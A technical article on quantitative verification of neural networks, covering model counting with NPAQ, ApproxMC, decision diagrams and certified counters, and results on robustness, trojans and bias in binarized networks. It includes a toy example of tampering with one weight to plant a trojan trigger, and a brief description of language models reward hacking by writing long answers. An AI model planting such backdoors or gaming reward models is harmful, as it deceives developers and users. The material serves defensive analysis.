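# Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Use in Security Analysis

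## What it means to verify a property quantitatively

Quantitative verification of a neural network determines, with a stated guarantee, how many of the network's inputs have some property, or the total probability of those inputs. It grew out of qualitative verification, which checks only whether any input breaks a rule. A qualitative verifier takes a region of inputs and returns either a proof that the rule holds everywhere in the region or a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the rule. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still defines verification this way, and most verification tools address this form of the problem.

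A proof shows that a property holds for every input in a region, but a counterexample shows only that it fails for at least one, which might be the only bad input or one of billions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and its output must not be negative. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so a qualitative (yes/no) verifier reports a violation and stops. On a grid of inputs spaced 0.01 apart, the output is negative at 8,951 of the 10,201 points, or 87.7%. The verifier would have given the same answer if the network had failed only at (1, 0). For the same reason, it can't help someone choose between two networks that both have a counterexample.

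The way people make neural networks gives a further reason to want the number. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings on randomly drawn examples until it does well on most of them, and nobody writes down the rule it computes, so some wrong answers are to be expected. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, argue that the existence of a bad input is unsurprising, and that the informative question is whether there are enough of them to be meaningful. They add that designers usually claim only that a system behaves well with high probability. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, give the example of a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car. Training it to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, and the manufacturer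 still has to decide whether to put the car on the road.

Quantitative verification has not replaced yes/no verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalises eight yes/no questions about the security of networks, such as whether an output leaks a private part of the input. An attacker who can search for bad inputs needs to find only one, so having a small share of bad inputs does not by itself make a network secure.

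### Networks, properties and distributions

Here, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label, a score or an action. Its layers are made up of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, using weights set by training, and then applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation. In the small network above, the first weighted sums turn (1, 0) into (5, −1), the activation replaces negative numbers with zero to give (5, 0), and a last weighted sum gives −5.

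A binarized neural network has weights and activations that take only two values, usually −1 and +1. Engineers use binarized networks on small devices because these networks need little memory. They also suit counting, since a network that takes n bits as input has exactly 2ⁿ possible inputs. For networks that take real numbers as input, one can count points on a fine grid, as Marzari and colleagues do, or work with probabilities instead of counts.

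A property is a yes/no statement about a network's inputs and outputs, such as "a changed image gets a different label". One can state it as a bad event ("the label changes") or as the rule that the event breaks ("the label stays the same"). The inputs that satisfy the first are those that violate the second, so one count covers both. Properties can also compare two runs of a network. To test for bias, Baluta and colleagues give a network two records that differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender and count how often the prediction stays the same.

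The input space is the set of inputs that the property ranges over, and the input distribution fixes how likely each of them is. Together with the property they determine the violation probability, written p: the chance that an input drawn from the distribution violates the property. (When a network answers at random, as a language model does, p can instead be the chance that a drawn response violates it.)

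Adversarial examples and trojans come up often in security work. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the network classifies it differently. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial density as a measure of robustness. It is the share of misclassified inputs among all those within a given distance of a chosen input. A trojan, often called a backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a network and that a chosen pattern in the input, the trigger, sets off. For example, a face-recognition network with a trojan might identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same employee.

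Measuring a trojan's effectiveness by counting requires knowing its trigger. If the trigger is unknown, one must determine whether some single trigger works on all the inputs in question. Wurm proved that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, this problem is one level of computational complexity above certifying robustness.

### A network with three inputs

Baluta and colleagues work through a binarized network small enough to write out in full. It reads three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs 1 on 011, 101 and 111, and 0 on all other inputs. Suppose an attacker wants the network to output 0 (the target output) whenever x₃ = 1 (the trigger). The last column of the table gives the outputs after the attacker changes one weight.

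| Input (x₁x₂x₃) | Trigger present | Original output | Output after tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 |

We count the inputs that satisfy the property "x₃ is 1 and the output is 0". In the original network, only 001 does. That is one in eight of all inputs, or one in four of those that carry the trigger. The violation rate that Marzari and colleagues define divides by the number of inputs that meet the property's precondition, so it is one in four when the trigger is the precondition.

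After the tampering, two inputs satisfy the property, 001 and 011, so the attack now works on half of the triggered inputs. The example also includes a clumsier attack, which sets all the input weights of three of the network's inner units to zero and leaves every output as it was. The count stays at one there, which correctly shows that the attacker achieved nothing. A qualitative verifier, asked whether any triggered input gives 0, would answer yes for all three networks, including the one nobody has touched. (The clean network's count matters too. It is the base rate against which to judge the tampered one.)

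One can read the count off a table when the input has three bits, but the table for a hundred bits would be far too large, so a counting tool has to translate the network into a logical formula and count that formula's solutions.

### From a count to a probability

If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely (a uniform distribution), the violation probability is the number of violating inputs divided by 2ⁿ. The original network has one violating input out of eight, so p = 1/8. Any use of a plain count to measure risk implicitly assumes a uniform distribution.

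Suppose instead that the trigger is always present and that x₁ and x₂ are each 1 with probability q, independently. The original network outputs 0 only when both are 0, so p = (1 − q)². The tampered network outputs 0 whenever x₁ is 0, so p = 1 − q. Although the networks and the property stay the same, the effect of the tampering depends on q. At q = 0.5, the uniform case, p is 0.25 for the original network and 0.5 for the tampered one, so the tampering doubles the attacker's success. At q = 0.9, the values are 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold increase. At q = 0.1, they are 0.81 and 0.9, so the tampering makes little difference.

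Changing the input distribution can even reverse the ranking of two networks. A third network might give the attacker's output on only two triggered inputs, 011 and 101. It would have twice as many violating inputs as the original, but at q = 0.1 its violation probability would be 0.18, compared with 0.81 for the original.

This arithmetic is weighted counting, which Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) describe in general form in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*. Each variable gets a weight w for being true and 1 − w for being false, the weight of an assignment is the product of its variables' weights, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Baluta and colleagues counted with equal weights in 2019 and left other distributions to future work. Other methods take the distribution as an input. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) treat the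 counting problem as the special case in which inputs are uniformly distributed, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume Gaussian noise on the inputs, as one might for a sensor, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. Gaussian values have no upper or lower limit, so there is no finite set of inputs to count, and the property can only be measured as a probability.

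A uniform distribution can also put most of its weight on the largest changes allowed. A black-and-white image of 100 pixels has about 79 million versions that differ from it in at most five pixels, and about 95% of them differ in exactly five. The adversarial density over that set therefore depends almost entirely on how the network handles five-pixel changes. A network that failed on every one-pixel change and nowhere else would have a density of roughly one in 800,000.

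The right input distribution depends on where the network will run, and it is often unknown. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, lists the fact that inputs may come from an unknown distribution among the reasons that security claims about networks are hard to state precisely.

### Four kinds of answer

Computing p exactly is usually infeasible for larger networks. Deciding whether a violating input exists is already NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting all such inputs is #P-complete. Practical methods therefore make different compromises.

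- A count with an (ε, δ) guarantee is a number within a factor 1 + ε of the true count, except with probability at most δ.
- A threshold decision reports whether p is at most θ or above θ + η, with error probability at most δ.
- Certain bounds are a lower and an upper limit on p that hold without any chance of statistical error.
- An estimate without a guarantee is a single figure for p with no proved limit on how wrong it might be.

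The (ε, δ) guarantee is strict because it bounds the relative error. If the true count is 1,000 and ε is 0.5, the reported count must fall between 667 and 1,500. The reported count must be 0 if the true count is 0, and cannot be 0 otherwise. A method with this guarantee therefore also determines whether any input violates the property, up to the error probability δ. Random sampling cannot do this when violations are rare, because if only one input among 2¹⁰⁰ violates the property, a sampler will in practice never draw it.

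A threshold decision requires much less. With θ = 0.1, a network that fails one time in eleven and a network that fails one time in a billion both pass. If η = 0.001, either answer is acceptable for a network with p = 0.1005, because p lies between θ and θ + η. Baluta and colleagues proposed this form in 2020 for cases where it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small. It requires only the network's outputs on sampled inputs.

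Some bounds hold with certainty, so they need no δ. Boetius and colleagues call methods whose proofs hold only with a preset probability "probably sound", and argue that high-risk uses call for bounds that are certain to hold. Such bounds may be loose. For example, "between 0 and 1" is a correct bound on any probability, but it is uninformative. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds for language models, where the randomness lies in the model's response to a fixed prompt.

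Webb and colleagues' estimate of p comes without a guarantee, but it is still useful, especially for rare failures in networks too large for the other methods. Anyone can confirm a violation their method finds by running the network on that input. If the method finds none, that is statistical evidence that p is tiny, but not proof that p is zero.

Some methods return the violating region, which shows where failures occur as well as how common they are. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses boxes to approximate the set of inputs that produce a given output. The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that few points in the boxes fall outside this set and that the boxes cover a specified share of it. A developer can use the boxes to debug a network or to avoid risky inputs once the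 network is running.

Every quantitative answer is about one property and one distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees, like any verifier's, hold relative to the given specification. They judge each response with an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether a complete response satisfies the property. If the oracle is a filter that misses some kinds of toxic text, the bounds on passing the filter remain correct, but the model may be more toxic than they suggest.

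The distribution can also change, and with reward models, training itself changes it. A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score responses, and its scores are then used to train another model. Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality it stands for. For example, a language model may learn to write long explanations because the reward model associates length with quality (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scoring error that is rare among the original model's responses can become common once training has adapted the model to the scores. A violation probability measured before that training would still be correct for the old responses but could be far too low for the new ones.

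## Turning a network into a formula and counting its solutions

In 2019 Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), a tool that translates a binarized network and a property into one logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. NPAQ turns each unit of the network into a condition on how many of its inputs are on, each condition into a small sorting circuit, and the circuits into a list of clauses that a general-purpose solver can work with. A counting program called ApproxMC then computes the estimate from these clauses.

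### From a unit to a condition on its inputs

The first inner unit of the three-input network from the previous section has weights 1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −2.0. Each input is −1 (off) or +1 (on), so the unit starts by computing x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.0. Next comes batch normalisation, a rescaling step: subtract μ, divide by σ, multiply by α and add γ, where training has set all four constants. Here μ = −0.37, σ = 1.0, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0, which gives

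0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.0 + 0.37) + 2.0.

The unit switches on if this value is at least 0. Moving the constants to the right-hand side gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. To get variables that are 0 or 1, we substitute xᵢ = 2bᵢ − 1. The condition becomes 2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − 3 ≥ −0.87, or b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of zeros and ones is a whole number, so this is equivalent to b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 2, which has no decimals. The unit is therefore on exactly when at least two of its three inputs are on.

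Every unit in a binarized network reduces to a cardinality constraint, which is a condition of the form "at least k of these are true." An input with weight −1 counts toward k when the input is off, written ¬x, and a negative α reverses the inequality. The reduction works because all the weights have the same size. With arbitrary real weights, the unit's output would depend on which inputs are on as well as how many.

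With the inputs now written as 0 or 1, the five inner units of the example are:

- v₁ is on when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2
- v₂ is on when x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₃ is on when ¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1
- v₄ is on when x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1
- v₅ is on when ¬x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1

The network outputs 1 when all five are on. (The paper's figure has two versions of v₅. The other one, ¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ ≥ 1, contradicts the truth table next to it, because it would make the output 0 on 101 and 1 on 110.)

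The constraints also show why one attack on this network fails and the other succeeds. Units v₂, v₃ and v₄ each turn off for only one input (010, 100 and 001 respectively). All three inputs have fewer than two bits on, so v₁ already excludes them, and disabling the three units changes no output. The successful attack removes x₂ from v₁, which leaves x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 and turns the output off for 011.

Properties are encoded the same way. For example, "at most five pixels differ from this image" becomes a cardinality constraint on the pixel differences. The formula also has to exclude bit patterns that don't represent valid data, or the count could include invalid inputs. The census records that Baluta and colleagues used have five categories for race, which take three bits. Three bits can hold eight values, so the formula must exclude the three unused ones.

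### From conditions to clauses

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. It usually takes formulas in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause requires at least one of several variables (or negated variables) to be true. Writing a cardinality constraint directly in this form is impractical for a unit with many inputs. For example, "at least 50 of these 100 inputs are on" needs a clause for every group of 51 inputs, requiring at least one input in the group to be on, and there are about 10²⁹ such groups.

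Sorting avoids this problem. If a circuit sorts the input bits so that the ones come first, at least k inputs are 1 exactly when the k-th sorted bit is 1. The circuit is built from comparators, each of which takes two bits and outputs the larger followed by the smaller. NPAQ arranges the comparators as in merge sort and keeps only as many sorted bits as the constraint requires. Each comparator output becomes a new variable, and a few clauses link it to the comparator's inputs.

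In the resulting formula, a constraint on n inputs needs on the order of n log² c variables and clauses, where c is the largest bound in the network. For l layers of m units with n inputs each, the total is on the order of m·n·l, plus s²·n for an output layer that chooses among s labels (s is squared because the encoding compares labels in pairs). Baluta and colleagues encoded every network they tried in at most a minute.

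### Why preserving satisfiability is not enough

The new variables cause no problems in ordinary verification, which only requires that the translated formula have a solution exactly when the original does. Two such formulas are called equisatisfiable, but they can have very different numbers of solutions.

For example, translating the tampered unit above, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, requires one comparator with outputs y₁ and y₂, plus the requirement that y₂ is true. The original constraint has one solution, with both inputs on, but the translated formula has two because its clauses leave y₁ free to be true or false when y₂ is true. Twenty such free variables would multiply the count by about a million. Dividing the count afterwards would not correct it in general, because different inputs can leave different numbers of variables free.

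Baluta and colleagues therefore require a stronger relation, which they call equi-witnessability. Let φ be a formula over variables t, and ψ a formula over a larger set that contains t. Then φ is equi-witnessable to ψ if

- every solution of φ extends to at least one solution of ψ by giving values to the extra variables, and
- every solution of ψ, restricted to t, is a solution of φ.

Their first lemma is that such a translation preserves the count under projected counting, which counts distinct settings of t and ignores the other variables. The first condition ensures that restricting ψ's solutions to t gives every solution of φ, and the second ensures that it gives nothing else. The two sets are therefore the same size. In the comparator example, both solutions of the translated formula have x₁ = x₃ = 1, so the projected count is 1, which matches the original formula's count.

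The second lemma lets us translate a network piece by piece. If φ₁ is equi-witnessable to ψ₁ and φ₂ to ψ₂, then "φ₁ and φ₂" is equi-witnessable to "ψ₁ and ψ₂", as long as the two translations share no extra variables. Any setting that satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂ can be extended to a solution of ψ₁ and, separately, to a solution of ψ₂. These extensions agree on the original variables and share no others, so they combine into a single solution. If both translations used the same extra variable y, it might have to be true in one extension and false in the other, and the two could not be combined.

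A network's input determines the value of every inner unit and of the output, so each input corresponds to exactly one assignment of values to them. The number of inputs with the property is therefore the number of solutions of the whole formula projected onto the input variables. Every step up to this point is exact, so all the error in NPAQ's answer comes from the counter.

### What makes counting hard

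Baluta and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-hard, even for binarized networks. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems of counting solutions when a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

The proof runs the translation backwards and builds a network from an arbitrary formula. Each clause becomes a unit that is on unless every part of the clause is false, and a final unit is on only if all the clause units are. The network then outputs 1 exactly on the formula's solutions, so anyone who could count those inputs could count the solutions of any formula. (For a clause with m parts, the paper gives the unit a bias of m. That makes the sum exactly 0 when every part is false, which would leave the unit on. A bias of m − 1 gives the behaviour that the proof needs.)

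A polynomial-time algorithm for exact counts would therefore prove P = NP. It would also make every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, solvable in polynomial time, because Toda showed in 1989 that a single call to such a counter is enough. Approximate counting is also hard. The construction preserves the number of solutions exactly, and an (ε, δ) count distinguishes zero solutions from one, so a polynomial-time randomized algorithm with that guarantee would decide satisfiability. Unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists expect, no polynomial-time sampling scheme can guarantee an (ε, δ) count for all networks.

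Stockmeyer showed that an (ε, δ) count takes only polynomial time if the algorithm can query an NP oracle, a subroutine that settles satisfiability in one step. Nobody has such a subroutine, but a SAT solver can stand in for it. Solvers take exponential time in the worst case, but they handle many formulas with millions of variables because formulas from real designs have structure that the solver can exploit. The problem is still hard, but the difficulty is now in the solver calls, some of which run out of time.

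### Counting with random parity constraints

ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), estimates a large number of solutions by counting a small random part of them. It picks that part using parity constraints. To build each constraint, it includes each input variable with probability 1/2, then chooses "odd" or "even" with equal probability. A solution meets the constraint if the number of included variables that are on has the chosen parity.

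Any given solution passes such a test with probability 1/2, and the outcomes for any two different solutions are independent. After m tests, about 1/2ᵐ of the solutions remain, and these make up one "cell". The independence limits how much the cell's size varies. If the expected size is 45, the standard deviation is at most √45, or about 6.7.

The example network outputs 1 on 011, 101 and 111. The constraint "x₁ + x₂ is odd" keeps 011 and 101, and doubling gives an estimate of 4. The constraint "x₁ + x₂ is even" keeps only 111 and gives 2. Neither is right, but the average is 3, the true count. With so few solutions ApproxMC would not use parity constraints at all, as the full procedure shows:

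1. Ask the solver for solutions one at a time, forbidding each input pattern once it has turned up. If they run out before reaching a set threshold, return the exact count.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer solutions than the threshold remain.
3. Count those, and multiply by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of constraints added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh constraints, and return the median of the results.

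The threshold depends on the tolerance ε. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)², which is about 72 solutions at ε = 0.8 and about 1,299 at ε = 0.1. A smaller ε requires more solutions per cell because the relative fluctuation in a cell's count shrinks as the count grows.

The error probability δ determines the number of rounds. A single round's estimate falls outside the allowed range with probability at most 0.36. The median of nine rounds can be wrong only if at least five of the estimates are wrong, which happens with probability at most 0.19 if the rounds are independent. Nine rounds are therefore enough for δ = 0.2, while seven would leave an error probability of up to 0.22.

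In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a formula has 180 solutions. One parity constraint leaves about 90, which is too many at ε = 0.8, and a second leaves about 45. The counter returned an estimate of 184.

Each added constraint can only remove solutions, so a search similar to binary search finds the right m. The total number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of input variables, but individual calls can be slow. A random parity constraint on 100 inputs involves about 50 of them, and writing it directly would take 2⁴⁹ clauses. ApproxMC uses the solver CryptoMiniSat, which handles parity constraints natively using the elimination method for solving systems of linear equations. Even so, long parity constraints make solving much harder in practice, as Meel noted in his thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018). Earlier attempts to shorten them gave up the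 (ε, δ) guarantee. In *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020), Meel and Akshay shortened the constraints and measurably increased speed while keeping strong guarantees.

### How far NPAQ scaled

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. The smallest had two inner layers, of 50 and 20 units, and the largest had three, of 200, 100 and 100. Some classified handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and the others predicted income from 66-bit census records. They used these networks and a set of properties to produce 1,056 formulae, the largest with about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulae, each within 24 hours.

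NPAQ solved 93.2% of the formulae within 12 hours and another 3.9% in the next 12. Of the 31 formulae that timed out, 27 came from the largest type of network. The number of solutions had little effect on the running time, which is an advantage over sampling, where rare events take the longest to estimate.

More precise counts took much longer to compute. The table gives the running times for three questions about bias in a network with inner layers of 50 and 20 units, along with the threshold that each ε implies.

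| ε | Threshold (solutions) | Marital status | Gender | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 72 | 0.34 h | 0.27 h | 0.27 h |
| 0.5 | 118 | 0.80 h | 0.40 h | 0.42 h |
| 0.3 | 227 | 1.35 h | 0.62 h | 0.68 h |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 8.79 h | 3.23 h | 3.10 h |

The queries took 16 times as long on average at ε = 0.1 as at 0.8, close to the 18-fold rise in the threshold. Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 as well made two of the three queries nearly five times slower again, and the third timed out. For each query, the counts at different values of ε stayed within about 10% of each other, so the counter was far more accurate on these formulae than its guarantee required.

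Counting through a formula is worth the trouble when the set of inputs is too large to list. This was true of the questions about trojans and bias, which ranged over 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ inputs, more than any computer could try. The questions about adversarial inputs, which produced 26 of the 31 timeouts, ranged over at most 75 million images. Running a network of 50,000 parameters on that many images takes about 4 trillion elementary steps, which a modern processor can do in minutes. Checking every image would therefore have answered those questions exactly and sooner, although Baluta and colleagues describe such sets as too large to check one by one.

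### Exact counts from decision diagrams

In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) replaced the approximate counter with a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one input variable at a time and ends in "yes" or "no". Identical parts are merged to keep the chart small. The number of solutions below each node is the sum of the counts from its two branches, adjusted for any variables the chart skips, so one pass from the end of the diagram back to the start gives the exact total, with no ε or δ.

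Cardinality constraints suit these diagrams because a diagram only has to track how many inputs have been on so far. "At least two of three" needs four nodes, and "at least k of n" needs k × (n − k + 1). But joining the diagrams of successive layers can make them grow enormously. When covering all possible inputs to a network, the method took under a second at 16 inputs. At 36 inputs it took three hours and 153 million nodes, and at 64 it did not finish within the eight-hour limit.

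The exact-diagram method does much better on small neighbourhoods of a given image. Zhang and colleagues counted the misclassified images among the roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ that differ from a 784-pixel digit in at most six pixels, which took four minutes on average for one of their networks. At that distance, the method failed on all ten test images for two networks that took smaller, 100-pixel images but had 100 units in their first inner layer. NPAQ, which counts approximately, handled 96 free input bits, far more than the diagrams could, but the diagrams were between 5 and 1,340 times faster within a few pixels of an image.

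Zhang and colleagues also used exact counts to check 115 of NPAQ's estimates. Only 89 of them, or 77%, fell within the promised factor of 1.8, below the minimum of 80% guaranteed with δ = 0.2. The shortfall alone proves little, since a counter that was right exactly 80% of the time would do this badly in about one in four sets of 115 estimates. The size of the errors is odd, though, because the estimates had barely moved in the test of different values of ε, yet here 26 were off by more than a factor of 1.8.

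The exact figures are also questionable. For one network, the published average share of misclassified images rises from 26% within three pixels to 97% within four. The 97% average cannot be right, because the same paper reports that for four of the ten images at most 3% are misclassified within four pixels. A longer version of the work appeared as *Precise quantitative analysis of binarized neural networks* (2023).

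### Networks with more than two values

Many networks on phones and medical implants are quantized, meaning they store numbers with a few fixed binary places. This is coarser than floating point but much finer than using only −1 and +1. Because their weights differ in size, their units no longer reduce to cardinality constraints. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count solutions for these networks with a tool called VerQ2.

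VerQ2 splits the inputs by whether each unit's weighted sum falls at or below the lower limit, at or above the largest number the format can hold, or in between. It follows each case, collects the conditions on the inputs that lead there, and drops any combination of cases that a solver finds impossible. Each remaining combination gives a set of linear conditions on whole numbers, including conditions for the rounding at every step. VerQ2 passes each set to a program that counts its integer solutions, and the sum of these counts is the exact number of inputs that keep the right label.

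Their example uses two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Letting two of the measurements each take any of 33 values gives a neighbourhood of 1,089 possible inputs. Network A misclassifies 12 of these and network B misclassifies 273. Over 11 such neighbourhoods, however, B is more robust, classifying an average of 95.4% of inputs correctly against 90.4% for A. The lowest accuracy in any neighbourhood is 42.7% for A and 74.9% for B.

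The example shows how the numbers can be used, but not that the method is necessary, since one could check all 1,089 inputs by running the network on each. The method is difficult to scale up for two reasons. With up to three cases per unit, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of units. Each unit in the middle case also adds a variable to the final conditions, and Zhang, Ge and Ma found in their 2020 survey that LattE, one of the integer counters VerQ2 can use, can handle only about 16 variables. Networks with real-valued weights need different counting methods, which divide the input space into regions.

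### Counters that produce checkable answers

A bug in ApproxMC could make its estimate wrong, and nobody could tell from the estimate alone. To address this, Tan and colleagues proved the (ε, δ) guarantee once in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The counter also writes a certificate for each run, and a separate program, itself proved correct, uses it to check that the run followed the algorithm.

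The checker takes the random bits as given. For each round, it examines a list of solutions to confirm that too many remained before the final parity constraint was added, and it confirms that this constraint left exactly the solutions reported. The second check is computationally demanding because it needs a proof that no other solutions exist, but each round needs only one such proof, so there are nine at δ = 0.2. On a standard set of 1,896 counting problems, ApproxMC solved 1,211 and the version that writes certificates solved 1,202. The checker confirmed 84.7% of those certificates within the same time and memory limits.

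In the process, they found faults that neither users nor developers had noticed. The random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds sent the program into an infinite loop. The original proof had not stated that one of its steps requires ε to be at most 1. CryptoMiniSat also had a bug in how it handled parity constraints, and the bug dated from the development of a design called BIRD. NPAQ used a version of ApproxMC built on BIRD, so this bug might explain some of the stray estimates that Zhang and colleagues found, but no one has shown that it does.

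Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, brought certified counting to networks. Their main change was to drop the sorting circuits. They extended CryptoMiniSat to handle "at least k of these are on" directly. For each unit, the solver tracks how many inputs are on and how many are undecided. The unit must be on once k inputs are on, and off if the two totals add up to less than k. A formula that had needed millions of clauses now needs only one constraint per unit.

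They tested the new counter on 960 robustness problems that Baluta and colleagues had published, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. It gave fully certified answers to 86% of the problems. The best earlier approach, which used clauses, did so for 4% and was 218 times slower. Certification also exposed an error in Yang and colleagues' own solver that was hard to catch with ordinary testing.

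This is a large gain in speed and reliability, but it was measured on networks from 2019. Yang and colleagues describe the networks that earlier solver-based methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of units in a few layers, and their own counting results cover networks of the same size. Yes/no solvers with built-in support for such units already handle thousands of them. As of 2025, counting with a guarantee had been demonstrated on binarized networks of up to about 50,000 parameters, and a language model with billions of parameters has at least 20,000 times as many. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), which applies random parity constraints to planning under uncertainty, still describes model counting as "highly intractable".

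## What counting showed about adversarial inputs, trojans and bias

In 2019 Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to count how many slightly changed digit images a network mislabels, how many inputs a trojan works on, and how often a change of gender, race or marital status changes a predicted income. They used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 throughout, so each count should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true one with probability at least 80%. The bias results are the best supported. The robustness results are weaker than the paper suggests, and most of the inputs counted in the trojan and bias studies look nothing like real digits or real people.

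### Changed digit images

The robustness property, P1, is "image x differs from the original image b in at most r pixels and gets a different label":

Σⱼ (xⱼ ⊕ bⱼ) ≤ r and f(x) ≠ y_b

Here f is the network and y_b is the original image's label. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so the sum is the number of flipped pixels. Baluta and colleagues trained four networks on black-and-white digits of 10 × 10 pixels and drew 30 test images at random. They ran the count for each network and image at every r from 2 to 5, which made 480 formulae. The table gives the average share of changed images that satisfy P1.

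| Units in each inner layer | Accuracy | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% |

(The r = 2 column covers up to two flips. The other shares only fit the published counts if the total is the number of images with exactly three, four or five flips, although P1 reads "at most".)

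The shares rise with r for every network, as expected. The ranking of the networks depends on r. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network has the most adversarial inputs and the least accurate one the fewest, but both claims are true only at r = 5. With fewer flips, the 50–20 network has the most and the 100–50 network the fewest.

The r = 5 column is also the least complete. NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 images for the most accurate network and on 4 for the 100–50 network. If 38.70% is the average over the 13 images for which NPAQ finished, the average over all 30 could be from 17% to 73%. These numbers therefore don't show that higher accuracy reduces robustness.

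Zhang and colleagues published exact counts in 2021 that, if anything, point the other way. They looked for safe distances around ten digits in each of four networks. The most accurate network, at 88%, made no mistakes within six pixel flips for eight of the ten digits. But it took 784-pixel images and the other three took 100-pixel ones, so six flips changed a far smaller share of each image.

It also matters whether y_b is the true digit or the network's own label for the original image, which P1 does not specify. Zhang and colleagues use the true digit. If the network already mislabels the original, most of the images around it count as adversarial, even though no change was needed to cause the error. The network mislabeled the original in 14 of their 40 combinations of network and digit. For networks that mislabel 12% to 24% of test images, the choice of y_b could shift the average shares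 by many percentage points.

The study produced 960 robustness formulae, including those for the retrained networks below. In 2025, *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* found that 125 of them have no adversarial input. A yes/no verifier would have given the same answer, "violated", for the other 87%.

### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training means retraining a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Earlier research had suggested that plain binarized networks might be more robust than networks trained this way, and Baluta and colleagues tested this.

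They tried two defences. Defence 1 generates adversarial images from the training set in advance, then retrains on both the original and adversarial images. Defence 2 generates adversarial images during retraining and replaces half of each batch with them. Both flip up to two pixels, chosen with the fast gradient sign method, which quickly finds changes that increase a network's error. The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs within two flips for the same 30 images, after one and five passes through the training data.

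| Units in each inner layer | Plain | Defence 1, one pass | Defence 1, five passes | Defence 2, one pass | Defence 2, five passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

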